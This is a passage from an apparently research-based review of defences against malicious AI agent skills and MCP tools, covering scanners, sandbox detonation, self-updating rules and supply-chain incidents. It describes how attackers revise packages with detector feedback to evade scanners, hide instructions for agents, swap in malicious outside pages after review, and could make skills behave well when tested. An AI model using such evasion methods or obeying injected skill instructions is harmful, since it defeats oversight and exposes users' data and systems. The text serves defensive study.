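The low scores of the first two detectors are not good evidence that adaptation works. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Skill Security Scan caught only 8.7% of malicious skills and Snyk Agent Scan 28.7%, although nobody had revised those skills to evade them. In SkillMutator, the rule-based scanners missed most attacks from the start, and their detection rates rose and fell between versions without a steady decline.

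Revising the attacks modestly reduced detection by the language models. Detection of GPT-5.4's attacks fell from 92.1% for the first version to 85.5% after one revision, or five fewer of the 76 attacks. Detection of GPT-5.4-mini's attacks fell from 84.1% to 73.0% after one revision and reached a low of 68.3% at the third version. Later revisions lowered detection little further, and it sometimes rose again. Kim and colleagues suspect that the accumulated feedback made the instructions to the attacking model too long and unfocused. If so, detection levelled off because of a limit in this attacker, and a better organised one might have kept improving.

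The attacking models also sometimes refused to rewrite a file or returned it unchanged. By the last version, this happened in 42.9% of cases for GPT-5.4-mini, 23.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.2% for GPT-5.4. In those cases, the benchmark used the latest version the model had written. The detectors therefore appear stronger than they would against a criminal, who would not refuse.

Kim and colleagues conclude that catching attacks by a strong model requires a detector of comparable ability. Their results only partly support this, because stronger detectors caught more attacks whichever model wrote them, but the attacker's strength had no clear effect. GPT-5.4 detected attacks from all three models almost equally well, and GPT-4o-mini did worst against the attacker of middling strength.

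Attacks that suited the skill were also harder to detect. GPT-5.4 caught 91.6% of its own attacks when it applied all 13 types to every skill, but 86.8% when it chose the most plausible ones. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate dropped further, from 36.7% to 23.7%. A plausible setting seems to reduce detection more in weak models.

The researchers tested the altered skills only against scanners that check skills before installation, so nobody knows how many would have done harm when an agent used them. Some of the attacks that passed may have been too subtle to work.

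### A small detector trained on such attacks

Kim and colleagues also propose a defence, a detector small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware. They generated another 1,219 altered skills from 68 community skills and had GPT-5.4 write a four-step analysis of each. GPT-5.4 identified the skill's purpose, listed behaviour that went beyond it, named the security principles violated, and assigned a type of attack. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to produce the same kind of analysis.

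Before training, this model caught 17.1% of the 76 attacks written by GPT-5.4. After training, it caught 88.2%, or 67 attacks, one more than GPT-5.4 caught. The steps about behaviour and principles contributed most. A version trained only to state the skill's purpose caught one attack. Adding the search for behaviour beyond that purpose raised detection to 25.0%, and adding the principles raised it to 57.9%. A scan costs about 0.4 cents in rented computing time, compared with 2.8 cents with GPT-5.4.

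The false alarms are more of a problem. The detector flagged 8 of 100 skills that ClawHub listed as clean and 73 of 100 that it listed as suspicious. If the detector's 88.2% recall and 8% false-positive rate held on the example hub, with 160 malicious packages among 100,000, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be for malicious packages.

More importantly, the attacker never revised a package against the trained detector, because its feedback came from the three other scanners. The detector was also trained on attacks produced by the same procedure and model, although from different skills, so it may have learned patterns that another attacker's packages would not contain. Its 88.2% is a good result on a hard test set, but it does not measure resistance to adaptive attack. Measuring that would require giving the attacker access to the trained detector and starting the revisions again.

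### CAITLYN and what happens after an update

Defenders can adapt too. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes new detection rules from the attacks it has missed. The system inspects the files, search results and web pages that an agent reads while working, first with rules and then with a language model, but doesn't screen tool packages before installation. When an attack gets through, a separate part of the system drafts a rule, checks it against known attacks and harmless texts, and adds it only if it catches enough attacks without being too broad.

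The researchers first tested CAITLYN on 200 attacks of kinds it had not been built for. With CAITLYN's original rules, the attack success rate (the share of attacks in which the agent took the unauthorised action) was between 77% and 80% across three agents. After it added four new rules, the rate fell to about 39%.

The researchers then let an attacker read the four new rules and revise the blocked attacks. It could query the detector five times per attack, learning only whether the text had passed, and had to keep the attack's original target. Of the 113 attacks that CAITLYN had blocked on the OpenClaw agent, 50 contained fixed text that the rules matched and the attacker was not allowed to change. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 past the detector, which is 34% of all the blocked attacks but 60% of those it could revise. An attacker who can choose a new target might come closer to 60%.

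Liang and colleagues gave the 38 successful revisions back to CAITLYN, and after one update it caught them all. The false-positive rate on a set of harmless texts rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. All the rates reported for this set are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests that it holds 250 texts and that false alarms rose from one to five. With so few false alarms, the true increase could be much smaller or larger than the reported one. If the same rates applied to the example hub, false alarms would increase from about 400 to 2,000.

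The paper concludes that continuous adaptation closes such gaps quickly and at little cost. The experiment shows that CAITLYN can write rules for attacks it has been given. It does not show that the next round of attacks would be less successful, because the attacker had no chance to read the updated rules and try again. CAITLYN caught all 38 examples in the test, but this is weak evidence because it had used the same examples to write the update.

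Another experiment in the same paper better tests how well such rules carry over to new cases. CAITLYN processed nine families of attack one after another, wrote rules from some examples in each, and was then tested on 100 examples it had not seen. It caught 30 of them, compared with 16 before it had learned from any of these attacks. The false-positive rate stayed at 1.6%, so adding rules doesn't always increase false alarms. But CAITLYN still missed 70 examples, even though nobody had revised them to evade the new rules.

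The defender in the adaptive test had another advantage that a hub lacks, because the researchers told it exactly which attacks had escaped detection. On a hub, somebody first has to notice that a package is malicious, perhaps after it has harmed users, and the attacker can exploit the delay.

A more informative test would continue for several rounds. After each update, the attacker would read the new rules and revise the attack again, and the researchers would record the bypass rate, the false-positive rate and how much work each side did. If the bypass rate fell from round to round while the false-positive rate stayed level, the detector would be improving. If the bypass rate returned to a third after every update, each update would provide only temporary protection. If each update also raised the false-positive rate by another 1.6 percentage points, that rate would exceed 8% after five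 updates, which is about the rate at which the detector trained by Kim and colleagues started.

### How often real publishers conceal what a skill does

The attacks in these studies come from researchers, but some real publishers also go to the trouble of hiding what their skills do. Liu and colleagues found that 115 of their 157 confirmed malicious skills (73.2%) did something that a reader could not have inferred from the public description. This category is broad, and nearly half of the undocumented behaviours were connections to undisclosed addresses. Leaving a connection out of the description deceives the user, but a detector that reads the code may find it easily.

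Deliberate attempts to evade detection were much rarer. Hidden instructions made up 16 of the 632 harmful features the researchers labelled (2.5%). Of the 157 skills, 25 (15.9%) contained hidden instructions or disguised code.

These shares come from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026. Yang and colleagues later found no detectors in use on either hub, so publishers there had little reason to hide anything from a scanner. The survey also began by searching for suspicious patterns, so it would have missed skills that concealed them well. For both reasons, concealment could be more common on a hub that screens its packages. One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills, so the share of publishers who conceal things may differ greatly from the share of skills that do.

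Liu and colleagues also report that concealment is more common in more sophisticated attacks, rising from none of the basic skills to all of the advanced ones. This follows largely from their definitions, because the basic level excludes skills with undocumented behaviour and the advanced level requires it.

In October 2026, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* reported that some malicious skills conceal instructions from the people or programs checking them. The report, part of a series that analysed 35,878 skills, confirms that the practice has continued but doesn't establish how common it is. The evidence is enough to make adaptive testing worthwhile for a hub, but not enough to estimate what share of future attacks will be adaptive.

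### Why success rates from different studies cannot be ranked

The next table shows why we can't tell which detector is safer by comparing their published success rates. It includes the agent tests by Schmotz and colleagues for contrast.

| Study | What counts as success | Out of | What the attacker had | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, packing | The scanner no longer raises a finding that would block the skill | Skills the scanner first flagged | Rules, prompts and repeated scans | Over 90% |
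| Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.4 as attacker and detector | The detector does not report the inserted attack | All 76 final packages | Findings from three scanners, up to five versions | 13% |
| Liang and colleagues | The text passes the detector | 113 attacks first blocked | Four rules and five yes-or-no answers | 34% |
| Schmotz and colleagues, contextual instructions | The agent carries out the instruction | All attempts with no policy | No detector to evade | 41–79% |

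The 13% for GPT-5.4 includes packages it would have missed without any revision, while the first row excludes such packages. The attackers in the two studies also had different aims, information and willingness to continue. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 is seven times as hard to get past as the scanners in the first row. The last row measures what an agent does, so it can't be compared with the others at all.

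Even a single experiment can yield several correct escape rates, depending on the denominator, and a headline could use any of them. The 38 attacks that escaped CAITLYN are 60% of those the attacker could revise, 34% of those initially blocked, and 19% of the 200 attacks in the full set.

Comparing two detectors fairly requires the same starting packages, attacker, number of queries and proof of harm. The attacker also has to revise the packages separately for each detector. If the second detector is tested on packages revised against the first, it will usually look stronger than it is. This may have happened with the LLM judge in the Hong Kong study.

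## Running the package in a sandbox and judging what it does

An attacker can reword a malicious package in many ways, but the package still has to do something harmful. It has to read a password and send it somewhere to steal it, and it has to write or start a program to install malware. For this reason, Ji and colleagues argue that a detector should run a package in a sandbox and judge its effects. Their revised packages cut the detection rate of Cisco's rules from 98.6% to about 10%. Sandbox detectors have held up much better against revised packages than detectors that only read the files. But they miss any harm that does not occur during the test, and hardly anyone has tested them against an attacker trying to evade the sandbox itself.

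Running suspicious software in isolation is an old method of malware analysis, but skills complicate it in two ways. A skill acts through an agent, so stolen data can pass through the agent's context, where a monitor that records only program activity cannot track it. A skill can also create new instructions while it runs, so the agent may follow text that was not in the original package.

### How SkillDetonate works

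Ji and colleagues built a detector called SkillDetonate to deal with both complications. It works in five steps:

1. An ordinary agent uses the skill inside an isolated container. SkillDetonate records system calls, the requests through which programs ask the operating system to open files, start other programs or contact the network. It bases its verdict on these records and disregards the agent's own opinion of the skill.
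2. A filter controls access to files. The skill's own files open normally. If anything in the container tries to read a file on a list of sensitive ones, such as stored access keys, the filter returns a unique marker instead of the contents. For any other file, it reports that the file does not exist.
3. SkillDetonate follows the marked data. When a program reads it, every file that the program writes afterwards counts as marked too, so changing the form of the data does not hide its origin. The agent also receives only the marker, so if the marker turns up in something the agent sends, the data must have come from the sensitive file.
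4. If the skill creates new instruction files in its own folder, SkillDetonate passes them to the agent, which carries them out in the same session.
5. Two policies decide the verdict. The confidentiality policy forbids sending marked data to any outside address that is not on a trusted list. The integrity policy forbids writing outside permitted folders, and installing, downloading or running programs from untrusted sources.

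Neither policy depends on what the skill is for. SkillDetonate would catch the spreadsheet summariser described earlier only if the user's spreadsheet were on the list of sensitive files. A legitimate upload client handling the same file would then also trigger an alarm, unless the address it uploads to were on the trusted list. A company can fill in these lists for its own staff, but a public hub has to guess what belongs on them.

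### What SkillDetonate caught

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 synthetic malicious skills, 622 skills found in the wild and 50 benign skills. They also tested versions they rewrote or packed to evade scanners, and versions of the synthetic attacks altered with another group's evasion method. The table gives the share SkillDetonate flagged.

| Skills | Original | Rewritten | Packed | Other group's method | Average |
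|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, malicious | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Wild, malicious | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | – | 87.3% |
| Benign | 2% | 4% | 0% | – | 2.0% |

The paper also reports a 97% detection rate for synthetic attacks, which is the average of the first three columns (96.7%) and leaves out the other group's method. The 94.8% is the better summary because Ji and colleagues designed the rewriting and packing themselves and had both in mind when they built the detector.

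SkillDetonate's 2% false-positive rate comes from three false alarms in 150 runs covering only 50 different skills, so the true rate could easily be 5% or more. Even at 2%, on the example hub with 160 malicious packages among 100,000, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms and 140 correct ones, so 6.5% of its alarms would be correct.

Ji and colleagues took the wild skills from MalSkillBench but left out 81 of its 703 because they could not reproduce the attacks in a single Linux sandbox. They argue that the obstacles were technical and that their recall is therefore a lower bound. A better sandbox might catch some of the 81, but a hub using theirs would probably miss them. If all 81 count as misses, recall on the unaltered wild skills falls from 87.6% to 77.5%.

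Most of the misses among the 622 occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out. A cautious agent is therefore a poor test subject, since it refuses the steps that would expose the skill, while a user's less cautious agent might follow them. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent to follow every branch of a skill's instructions, but they have not built one. Other misses occurred because the attack needed a working server, an account or an access key that the sandbox lacked, and a few because the run exceeded the 900-second limit.

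### What each part contributes

To find out which parts matter, the researchers removed one at a time and repeated the synthetic test.

| Version | Original | Rewritten | Packed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| Without following marked data | 99.3% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| Without running new instructions | 98.0% | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0.7% |

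Tracking where data goes hardly affects detection but prevents most false alarms. Without it, false alarms rose from 3 to 24 in 150 runs. A benign skill may read a sensitive file and also contact the network. Unless the detector knows whether the file's contents were sent over the connection, it can't distinguish that skill from one that steals them.

Running new instructions matters only for packed skills, where the detector catches nearly all of them with this step and misses most without it. The test used the team's own form of packing, so it shows that the step works on the kind of attack it was built for. Its performance against other attacks that unfold in stages is less certain.

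### Giving a skill the chance to misbehave

An ordinary test task may never create the conditions in which a skill does harm. *SkillSentry* therefore reads the package first to work out what the advertised task requires and what behaviour in the files might go beyond that. It then prepares a task and decoy files to trigger that behaviour. For example, one skill was advertised as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoys in the folder, gave no confirmation, and recorded the skill deleting files anyway.

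It also runs each task with and without the skill, because an agent may open files or run commands on its own initiative. Removing this comparison raised the average false-positive rate on two benchmarks from 3.2% to 10.0%.

The preliminary reading was essential. With it, SkillSentry caught 96.1% of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench and 94.7% of those in MalSkillBench. When it ran skills without that reading, it caught only 8% and 4%. The two low figures are consistent with samples of about 25 malicious skills each, so they are imprecise, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

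*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) also tailors a task and an environment to each skill. It caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and flagged 4 of 50 benign ones. If the agent spots a harmful step and refuses it, the detector still counts the skill as harmful. This addresses the main cause of SkillDetonate's misses, but it makes the verdict depend partly on the agent's reading of the files, as it does in a detector that never runs the skill.

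### Why a clean run is weak evidence

The same agent may obey an instruction on one run and not on the next. In a test of *AgentSpy* (2026), a monitor that records an agent's system calls, an agent performed five tasks with malicious skills, five times each, and carried out the injected behaviour in 18 of the 25 runs. If each run independently had a 28% chance of not showing the behaviour, three runs would all miss it only about 2% of the time. Repetition would help much less if the seven harmless runs came mostly from one or two tasks, because some attacks would then rarely trigger.

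A single run also triggers only a small part of what a package can do. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 6,309 skills from two hubs, ran nearly all of them in a sandbox, and separately had a language model read their files. About half the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but the sandbox recorded only about one in twelve doing so. One group of skills included a setup script that changes the agent's persistent configuration. No other file in those skills mentioned the script, so the agent never ran it.

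The two methods also flagged mostly different skills. Reading the files produced 303 threat flags and running the skills produced 44, but only 11 skills appeared in both groups. Nobody had established which skills were malicious, so the low overlap cannot show which method was right, but it does show that a run that raises no flag should not cancel a warning based on the files. The results also call for caution because the researchers' company built the scanner and most skills ran only once, with no comparison run.

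Some attacks leave nothing for a system monitor to record. A skill that makes an agent recommend one vendor over another changes only the wording of an answer. It opens no sensitive file and contacts no strange address, so it breaks neither of SkillDetonate's policies. Ji and colleagues excluded social-engineering attacks from their synthetic test as out of scope. Very few of MalSkillBench's wild skills target the agent itself, so the 87.3% is almost no evidence about this kind of harm.

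### Attackers who adapt to the sandbox

Ji and colleagues did not test SkillDetonate against an attacker trying to evade it, and no later study appears to have done so. Their revised skills targeted scanners that read files. They warn that a malicious skill could recognise a test environment and behave well there, as some ordinary malware does. They propose more realistic and varied sandboxes, and repeated runs with different prompts, but expect these measures to reduce the problem without solving it.

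Two other evaluations used skills altered to evade detection, but neither adapted them to a sandbox. Lan and Xiao revised 20 malicious skills over several rounds, using static scanners to choose which revision went forward. Their detector still caught 19 or 20 of the skills each time, but the attacker got no feedback from the sandbox. SkillSentry caught between 76% and 100% of skills altered by four published evasion methods, none of which was designed against it.

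One small experiment did give an attacker feedback from a sandbox. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studied skills that steer a coding agent towards a software package of the attacker's choosing. SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox made by Permiso Security, at first classed the skills as malicious. After the researchers used its stated reasons to revise the attack, SandyClaw lowered its verdict to "suspicious", with a runtime result of "benign". The revision also weakened the attack, cutting the share of coding tasks in which the model used the attacker's package from about 90% to 66%.

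The paper calls this a bypass, but it is one only where a suspicious package may still be installed. The experiment covered one model and one target package, and the harm was in what the agent wrote, which is hard for a sandbox to recognise. The experiment shows that an attacker can use feedback to change a sandbox's verdict, but not how often this would work for theft or malware, where the attacker has to cause a visible effect.

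### Combining three kinds of evidence

In November 2026, Truong-Le and colleagues published a detector that combines a static scan, a sandbox run and a final review by language models. The static scan uses 58,674 rules, which the team kept from about 115,000 after removing duplicates and unusable ones. A match counts only as evidence for the final review and cannot block a skill by itself.

In the sandbox, Claude Opus 4.8 uses the skill for up to 300 seconds. It is instructed to try harmless inputs, dry runs and tests, to skip anything dangerous, and to record what it skipped and why. Other tools log system calls, network traffic and changed files. Skipping dangerous steps is safer than letting an attack proceed, but the agent has to recognise a dangerous step to report it.

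Fixed rules turn the results of the run into a score. Each suspicious pattern starts at 40, 70 or 100 points according to its severity. The detector multiplies this by a factor for the quality of the evidence, from 0.45 for a vague remark by the agent to 1.15 for an action that several logs confirm. It then combines the patterns:

score = min(100, strongest pattern + 0.1 × sum of the others + bonus)

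The bonus, at most 15 points, rewards independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the run finds two suspicious steps in the skill's files, one of medium and one of low severity, and the agent neither carries them out nor blocks them as dangerous. Such evidence has a factor of 0.7, which makes the steps worth 49 and 28 points. The score before any bonus is 49 plus a tenth of 28, or 51.8, which is above the threshold of 35 for a malicious score. A dangerous step that the agent finds in the files and blocks counts for more, with a factor of 0.85 and a minimum of 85 points. The researchers did not test how much their results depend on these numbers.

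In the last stage, one model plans the investigation, smaller models examine particular findings, and an evaluator decides. The evaluator can ask for more evidence up to three times before the case goes to a person, though no case in the test needed human review.

Truong-Le and colleagues collected 400 malicious and 300 benign skills. They developed the detector on 560 and tested it on the other 140. They gave the same reviewing models different inputs to measure the value of each kind of evidence.

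| Evidence given to the reviewing models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills blocked, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static scan | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Contents and sandbox run | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The sandbox run improved results the most, mainly by preventing false alarms. Adding the static scan to it caught only five more malicious skills and lost none. With the static scan alone, the reviewers missed half of the malicious skills they had caught without it.

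One false alarm shows how the final stage can go wrong. A research tool's instructions included a standard installation command and the use of an access key. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold, and one finding in the report was that the installation command was benign. The evaluator still judged the tool malicious, with a score of 92.

The team ran each skill in the sandbox only once, so the study cannot show how much the verdicts would vary from run to run. The team acknowledges that it did not test skills revised to evade any part of the detector. It also did not record the total time per skill. The final review alone took a median of 109 seconds, and one in twenty reviews took more than seven minutes.

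### When a sandbox run is worth its cost

Running a single package is practical. SkillDetonate took 153 seconds and used 14,100 tokens per skill. SkillSpector took about as long with the cheaper models in the hub study but used far more tokens. SkillSentry took 119 seconds on one benchmark but used about 195,000 tokens per skill, because it runs each task several times.

Running every package in a catalogue is harder to justify. At SkillDetonate's speed, one machine would need 177 days to run 100,000 packages. Running them all may also add few findings. In the survey by Pandey and colleagues, running the skills raised only 33 threat flags that reading the files had not, and two of the three patterns behind the sandbox's flags were already known to cause false alarms.

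Running only the packages that a faster detector has flagged makes more sense than running them all. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this with 66,157 skills from ClawHub in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026). Their static analyser, which traces data through instructions and code together, flagged 2,473 candidates. The team ran these in a sandbox, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious. At 153 seconds each, the candidates would take one machine about four days to run, compared with 117 days for the full collection.

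In the example hub, Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would flag about 149 malicious packages and 6,290 benign ones. If SkillDetonate then ran all of these as a second stage, with the same error rates as in its own tests, it would confirm about 130 of the malicious packages and 126 of the benign ones. About half of the remaining alarms would be correct, up from 2.3%. Reviewers would need about 43 hours instead of 1,070, and the runs would take one machine 11 days. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a benign package that one detector flags is more likely than other benign packages to be flagged by another.

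A sandbox run is most useful for flagged packages that contain scripts, download software or create further instructions, since these can leave clear traces. It is least useful when a package needs a live account the sandbox cannot provide, or when the suspected harm is only in what the agent says. In the example, about 1 in 325 of the packages that skill-vetter flagged and SkillDetonate cleared would still be malicious, roughly twice the rate for the hub as a whole. A clean run therefore justifies moving a flagged package down the review queue, but not dismissing the alarm.

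## Deciding what to install and limiting the harm of a missed package

Some malicious packages get past both a detector and a sandbox run, and both examine a package only as it was on the day of the test. A hub or company still has to decide which publishers to accept, what a failed scan means, who reviews alarms, and what an installed package may access. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how much depends on these decisions.

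### A clean scan covers one moment

In June 2026, the security firm AIR described a test in which a package became dangerous without any change to its files. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill advertised as a tool for building web pages, which relied on setup instructions on a website AIR controlled. The scanners AIR tried, including those of Cisco, NVIDIA and skills.sh, marked the skill as safe. They examined only the submitted files, and the web page was harmless at the time. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that agents would run a program. The program only sent AIR the user's email address, which let the firm count the agents it had reached.

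AIR puts that number at about 26,000, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure, and *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) attributes it to AIR. The firm sells security products and was launching its own managed skill marketplace, so it had a commercial reason to publish an alarming result. The weakness is real whatever the number, because a scanner that reads only the package cannot detect a later change to a page outside it.

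Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack in which the skills changed after publication. The attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, identical to the originals |
| 11 July | The attacker makes them malicious, and they appear on the hub's trending list |
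| 13 and 20 July | The attacker publishes two related packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and others spot them within two hours and one hour |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the malicious skills |
| 2 August | The companies behind skills.sh and GitHub have removed them, within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The skills stayed malicious for three weeks, while someone spotted the Python packages in less than two hours. PyPI is older and has more people and programs checking new releases, which may explain the difference. But the comparison covers only one attacker, and the Python packages contained the malicious code themselves, which probably made them easier to recognise.

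The hub's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills. That total includes repeated installs and combines related skills, so nobody knows how many people the attack affected. Zenity (2026) announced a skill-analysis service along with the research, so it had a commercial interest, but archived pages from the hub support the dates.

Neither company tested which precautions would have stopped these attacks, but the way each attack worked suggests the following.

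| Precaution | AIR's test | The copied skills |
|---|---|---|
| Check the publisher | Little help, because an established marketplace had accepted the skill | Could reveal the imitation |
| Keep the reviewed version | No help, because the files did not change | Keeps the clean skill files for those who installed them before 11 July |
| Scan every update | No help | Gives a second chance to catch the attack |
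| Restrict outside content | Keeps the agent from the changed page | Blocks the connections needed to steal data |
| Restrict the agent's access | Limits what the program can reach | Limits which passwords it can steal |

### Whom to admit and when to hold a package

Popularity is weak evidence that a package is safe. AIR got its skill into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and the skill appeared to share that endorsement. The copied Paperclip skills gained installs while they were still clean.

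Following the link to a package from the project's official website is safer than searching a hub by name. A hub could also require publishers to prove that they control a project before using its name. Neither check rules out a dishonest publisher or a hijacked account, so a known publisher's packages still need a scan.

Waiting before installing a new release helps only if someone else checks it in the meantime. Waiting one day would have avoided both Python packages, but waiting two weeks after 11 July would not have avoided the skills.

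A person should inspect a package before it is installed if its scan failed or was incomplete, or if it sends the agent to outside instructions that nobody has reviewed. The second condition would have covered AIR's skill, because the scanners had read all of its files but not the outside instructions it sent the agent to.

Someone other than the person who requested the package should review an alarm, because the requester has a reason to dismiss it. The reviewer should record the reason for the decision and the exact version it covers. A hub's safety label should show the package version scanned and the scan date, so that users can tell whether the label applies to the files they are installing.

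### Pinning versions and scanning updates

Pinning means installing one reviewed version and refusing any other until someone reviews it. A publisher might change the files without changing the version number, so pinning requires a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files that reveals any change. Of the marketplaces studied in *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), only ClawHub provided version information, so a company that uses the others needs to save its own copies and calculate their hashes.

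Pinned packages miss later updates. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) examined 16,244 skills for software engineering and found that 58.8% had changed at least once within a year. Among 1,295 skills that people had copied from a public source and never edited, 40.2% had missed at least one update to the original. Some of those updates may have fixed security problems, so anyone who pins packages also needs to check regularly for new versions.

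At that rate, a company with 20 packages would see about 12 change each year. ClawHub's 85,130 skills would need at least 50,000 new scans a year, which would cost about $60 with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6, though people would still have to review the alarms. The true number may be lower, because *Inside the Skill Market* found that most of the ClawHub skills it examined had never changed after their first release.

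Updates need a full review even when they look minor. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) examined 3,159 skills and found that most revisions changed a rule or procedure the agent follows. A reviewer can save time by comparing the old and new text, but the detector should scan the whole package again, since a new sentence may be harmful only when combined with an older file.

Pinning a skill's folder does not pin everything the skill uses. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) points out that some dependencies may not exist until the agent uses the skill. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that skills also have no standard way to declare their dependencies, so a reviewer has to gather them from the header, instructions and scripts. The agent software needs updates too, since four major coding agents failed to hold a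 plugin at its pinned version, according to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*.

For MCP tools, the application should compare each tool's description with a saved copy whenever it connects, and stop using the tool if the description has changed. A company cannot pin the code of a server that runs on someone else's machine.

### Restricting outside content

*Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends checking every outside address in a skill against the skill's purpose before using it. This is worth doing, but like a scan, it can't catch changes made to the page afterward. If an agent needs an outside document, the company can save a copy inside the package, review it with the rest of the package, and block the original address.

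A package can be dangerous even if its author is not malicious. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that web addresses people had used only as placeholders were redirecting to scams. Checking authors would not have prevented this, but a list of permitted addresses would have, because nobody would have reason to put a placeholder on it. The list should be short, because the company is still exposed if a permitted site turns malicious.

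### Replacing a tool's own description

Two research systems try to reduce reliance on detectors. TrustDesc (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards the description that an MCP tool's author supplies and generates a new one from the tool's code. Malicious instructions in the original description therefore never reach the model, even if a detector would have missed them. Neither do exaggerated claims meant to make an agent prefer one tool over another, which contain no suspicious command for a detector to find.

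TrustDesc writes a tool's description from its code in three steps. It first finds the code that runs when an agent calls the tool and uses a language model to remove parts that the tool can never reach. It then removes the author's comments and promotional words, shortens long names, and has a model describe what the remaining code does. Finally, it turns the claims in this description into small tasks, runs those tasks with the tool, and deletes any claim that the results contradict.

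The generated descriptions were at least as useful as the originals. On 208 tasks with 52 tools, an agent succeeded 84.1% of the time with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones, averaged over four models used to write them. With the cheapest commercial model, each description cost 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds. A company would pay this once for each version of a tool, because a changed tool needs a new description.

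The evidence on security is more limited. Ye and colleagues collected seven publicly known poisoned tools, and none of the malicious or misleading wording survived in the new descriptions. With only seven tools, the true success rate could be as low as about 65%.

Ye and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who revised the names used in a tool's code over 15 rounds to make agents choose that tool over an otherwise identical one. If the names had no effect, agents would choose it half the time. The rate varied between 44.7% and 67.4% with no upward trend. Each round had only about 48 tasks, so even the highest rate could be due to chance. But an attacker would keep the most successful version, and they do not report testing that version again. The experiment also did not cover attempts to insert harmful commands.

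TrustDesc assumes that the code itself is not malicious. Ye and colleagues leave malicious code to existing scanners, which they consider effective, although the detectors tested on skills missed many code attacks. The method needs the source code, which rules out remote servers, and the current version handles only Python and TypeScript. It also doesn't work for skills, because a skill's instructions are the product and there may be no code from which to regenerate them.

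### Checking what a package says it needs

SkillFortify, the detector presented in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, compares the access that a package declares with the access its contents appear to require. It covers eight resources, including files, the network and the command line, and gives each a level:

none < read < write < admin

SkillFortify infers a package's level of access to each resource from its files, and reports a violation if any inferred level is higher than the declared one. A web address in the package, for example, implies at least read access to the network. The paper proves that a package with no violations cannot exceed its declared access, but the proof covers only operations the analyser extracts from the files, not commands a program puts together while running or the ways an agent might interpret written instructions.

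The comparison also needs a declaration, which the skill format does not require. A dishonest author can also declare whatever the attack needs. For example, a spreadsheet summariser that uploads files would pass if its author declared network access. The declaration is still useful, because a reviewer can ask why a summariser needs network access and the company can refuse that access.

SkillFortify detected 250 malicious skills, a recall of 92.6%, with no false alarms. Ordinary pattern matching was enough to catch all 250, so these results provide little evidence about the formal analysis.

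The test set was also easy. A program generated every package, and each malicious one contains a single type of attack. The attacks and the detector's patterns come largely from the same incident reports, so the detector was tested mostly on the kinds of attack it was built to find. The benign skills may include few that look suspicious. Real attacks that mix techniques or use persuasive language could well be harder to catch, although the paper calls 92.6% a lower bound for attacks that a scanner can find in a package's contents.

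SkillFortify did worst on attacks that depend on names, catching four of eight packages that imitated a popular name and none of eight that took the name of a company's private package. Finding these requires a list of genuine names, which is another reason to check the publisher separately.

SkillFortify can also write a lockfile, a record of the exact version and hash of every approved package. It produced identical lockfiles on repeated runs for all ten test configurations. A company could use the lockfile to pin packages to those versions without relying on the detector's verdict.

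### Reviewing packages together

Packages that pass review individually may be harmful together, because an agent can use information it gets through one package to take an action that another makes possible. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports that the rate of harmful outcomes in its tests was close to zero with single skills but averaged about a third when agents had two skills to combine.

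*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common such risks are. It defined ten forbidden combinations of access, such as reading files and contacting the network, and found 651 ClawHub skills that contained none of them individually. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 22% were flagged for containing a forbidden combination. A human audit of 200 flags implied that only about 18% of all flags were real risks.

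If those rates held for a company with 20 such skills, joint review would flag about 42 of the 190 pairs. About eight would be real risks, based on the researchers' estimate that 4% of all pairs are. A real risk here means a plausible route to harm, whether or not either author is malicious. The check takes less than a millisecond, but someone has to review the flagged pairs.

The same study gives a reason to restrict the agent as well as review its packages. When asked directly to carry out a harmful action, Claude Haiku 4.5 began it in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment that varied only the installed skills, agents complied most often with no skills installed. The agent's own access was enough to cause the harm, so removing a risky pair would not have prevented it.

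### Giving packages only the access they need

Least privilege means giving a package only the access its task requires. Unit 42 warns that a skill gets the agent's full authority when nothing isolates it.

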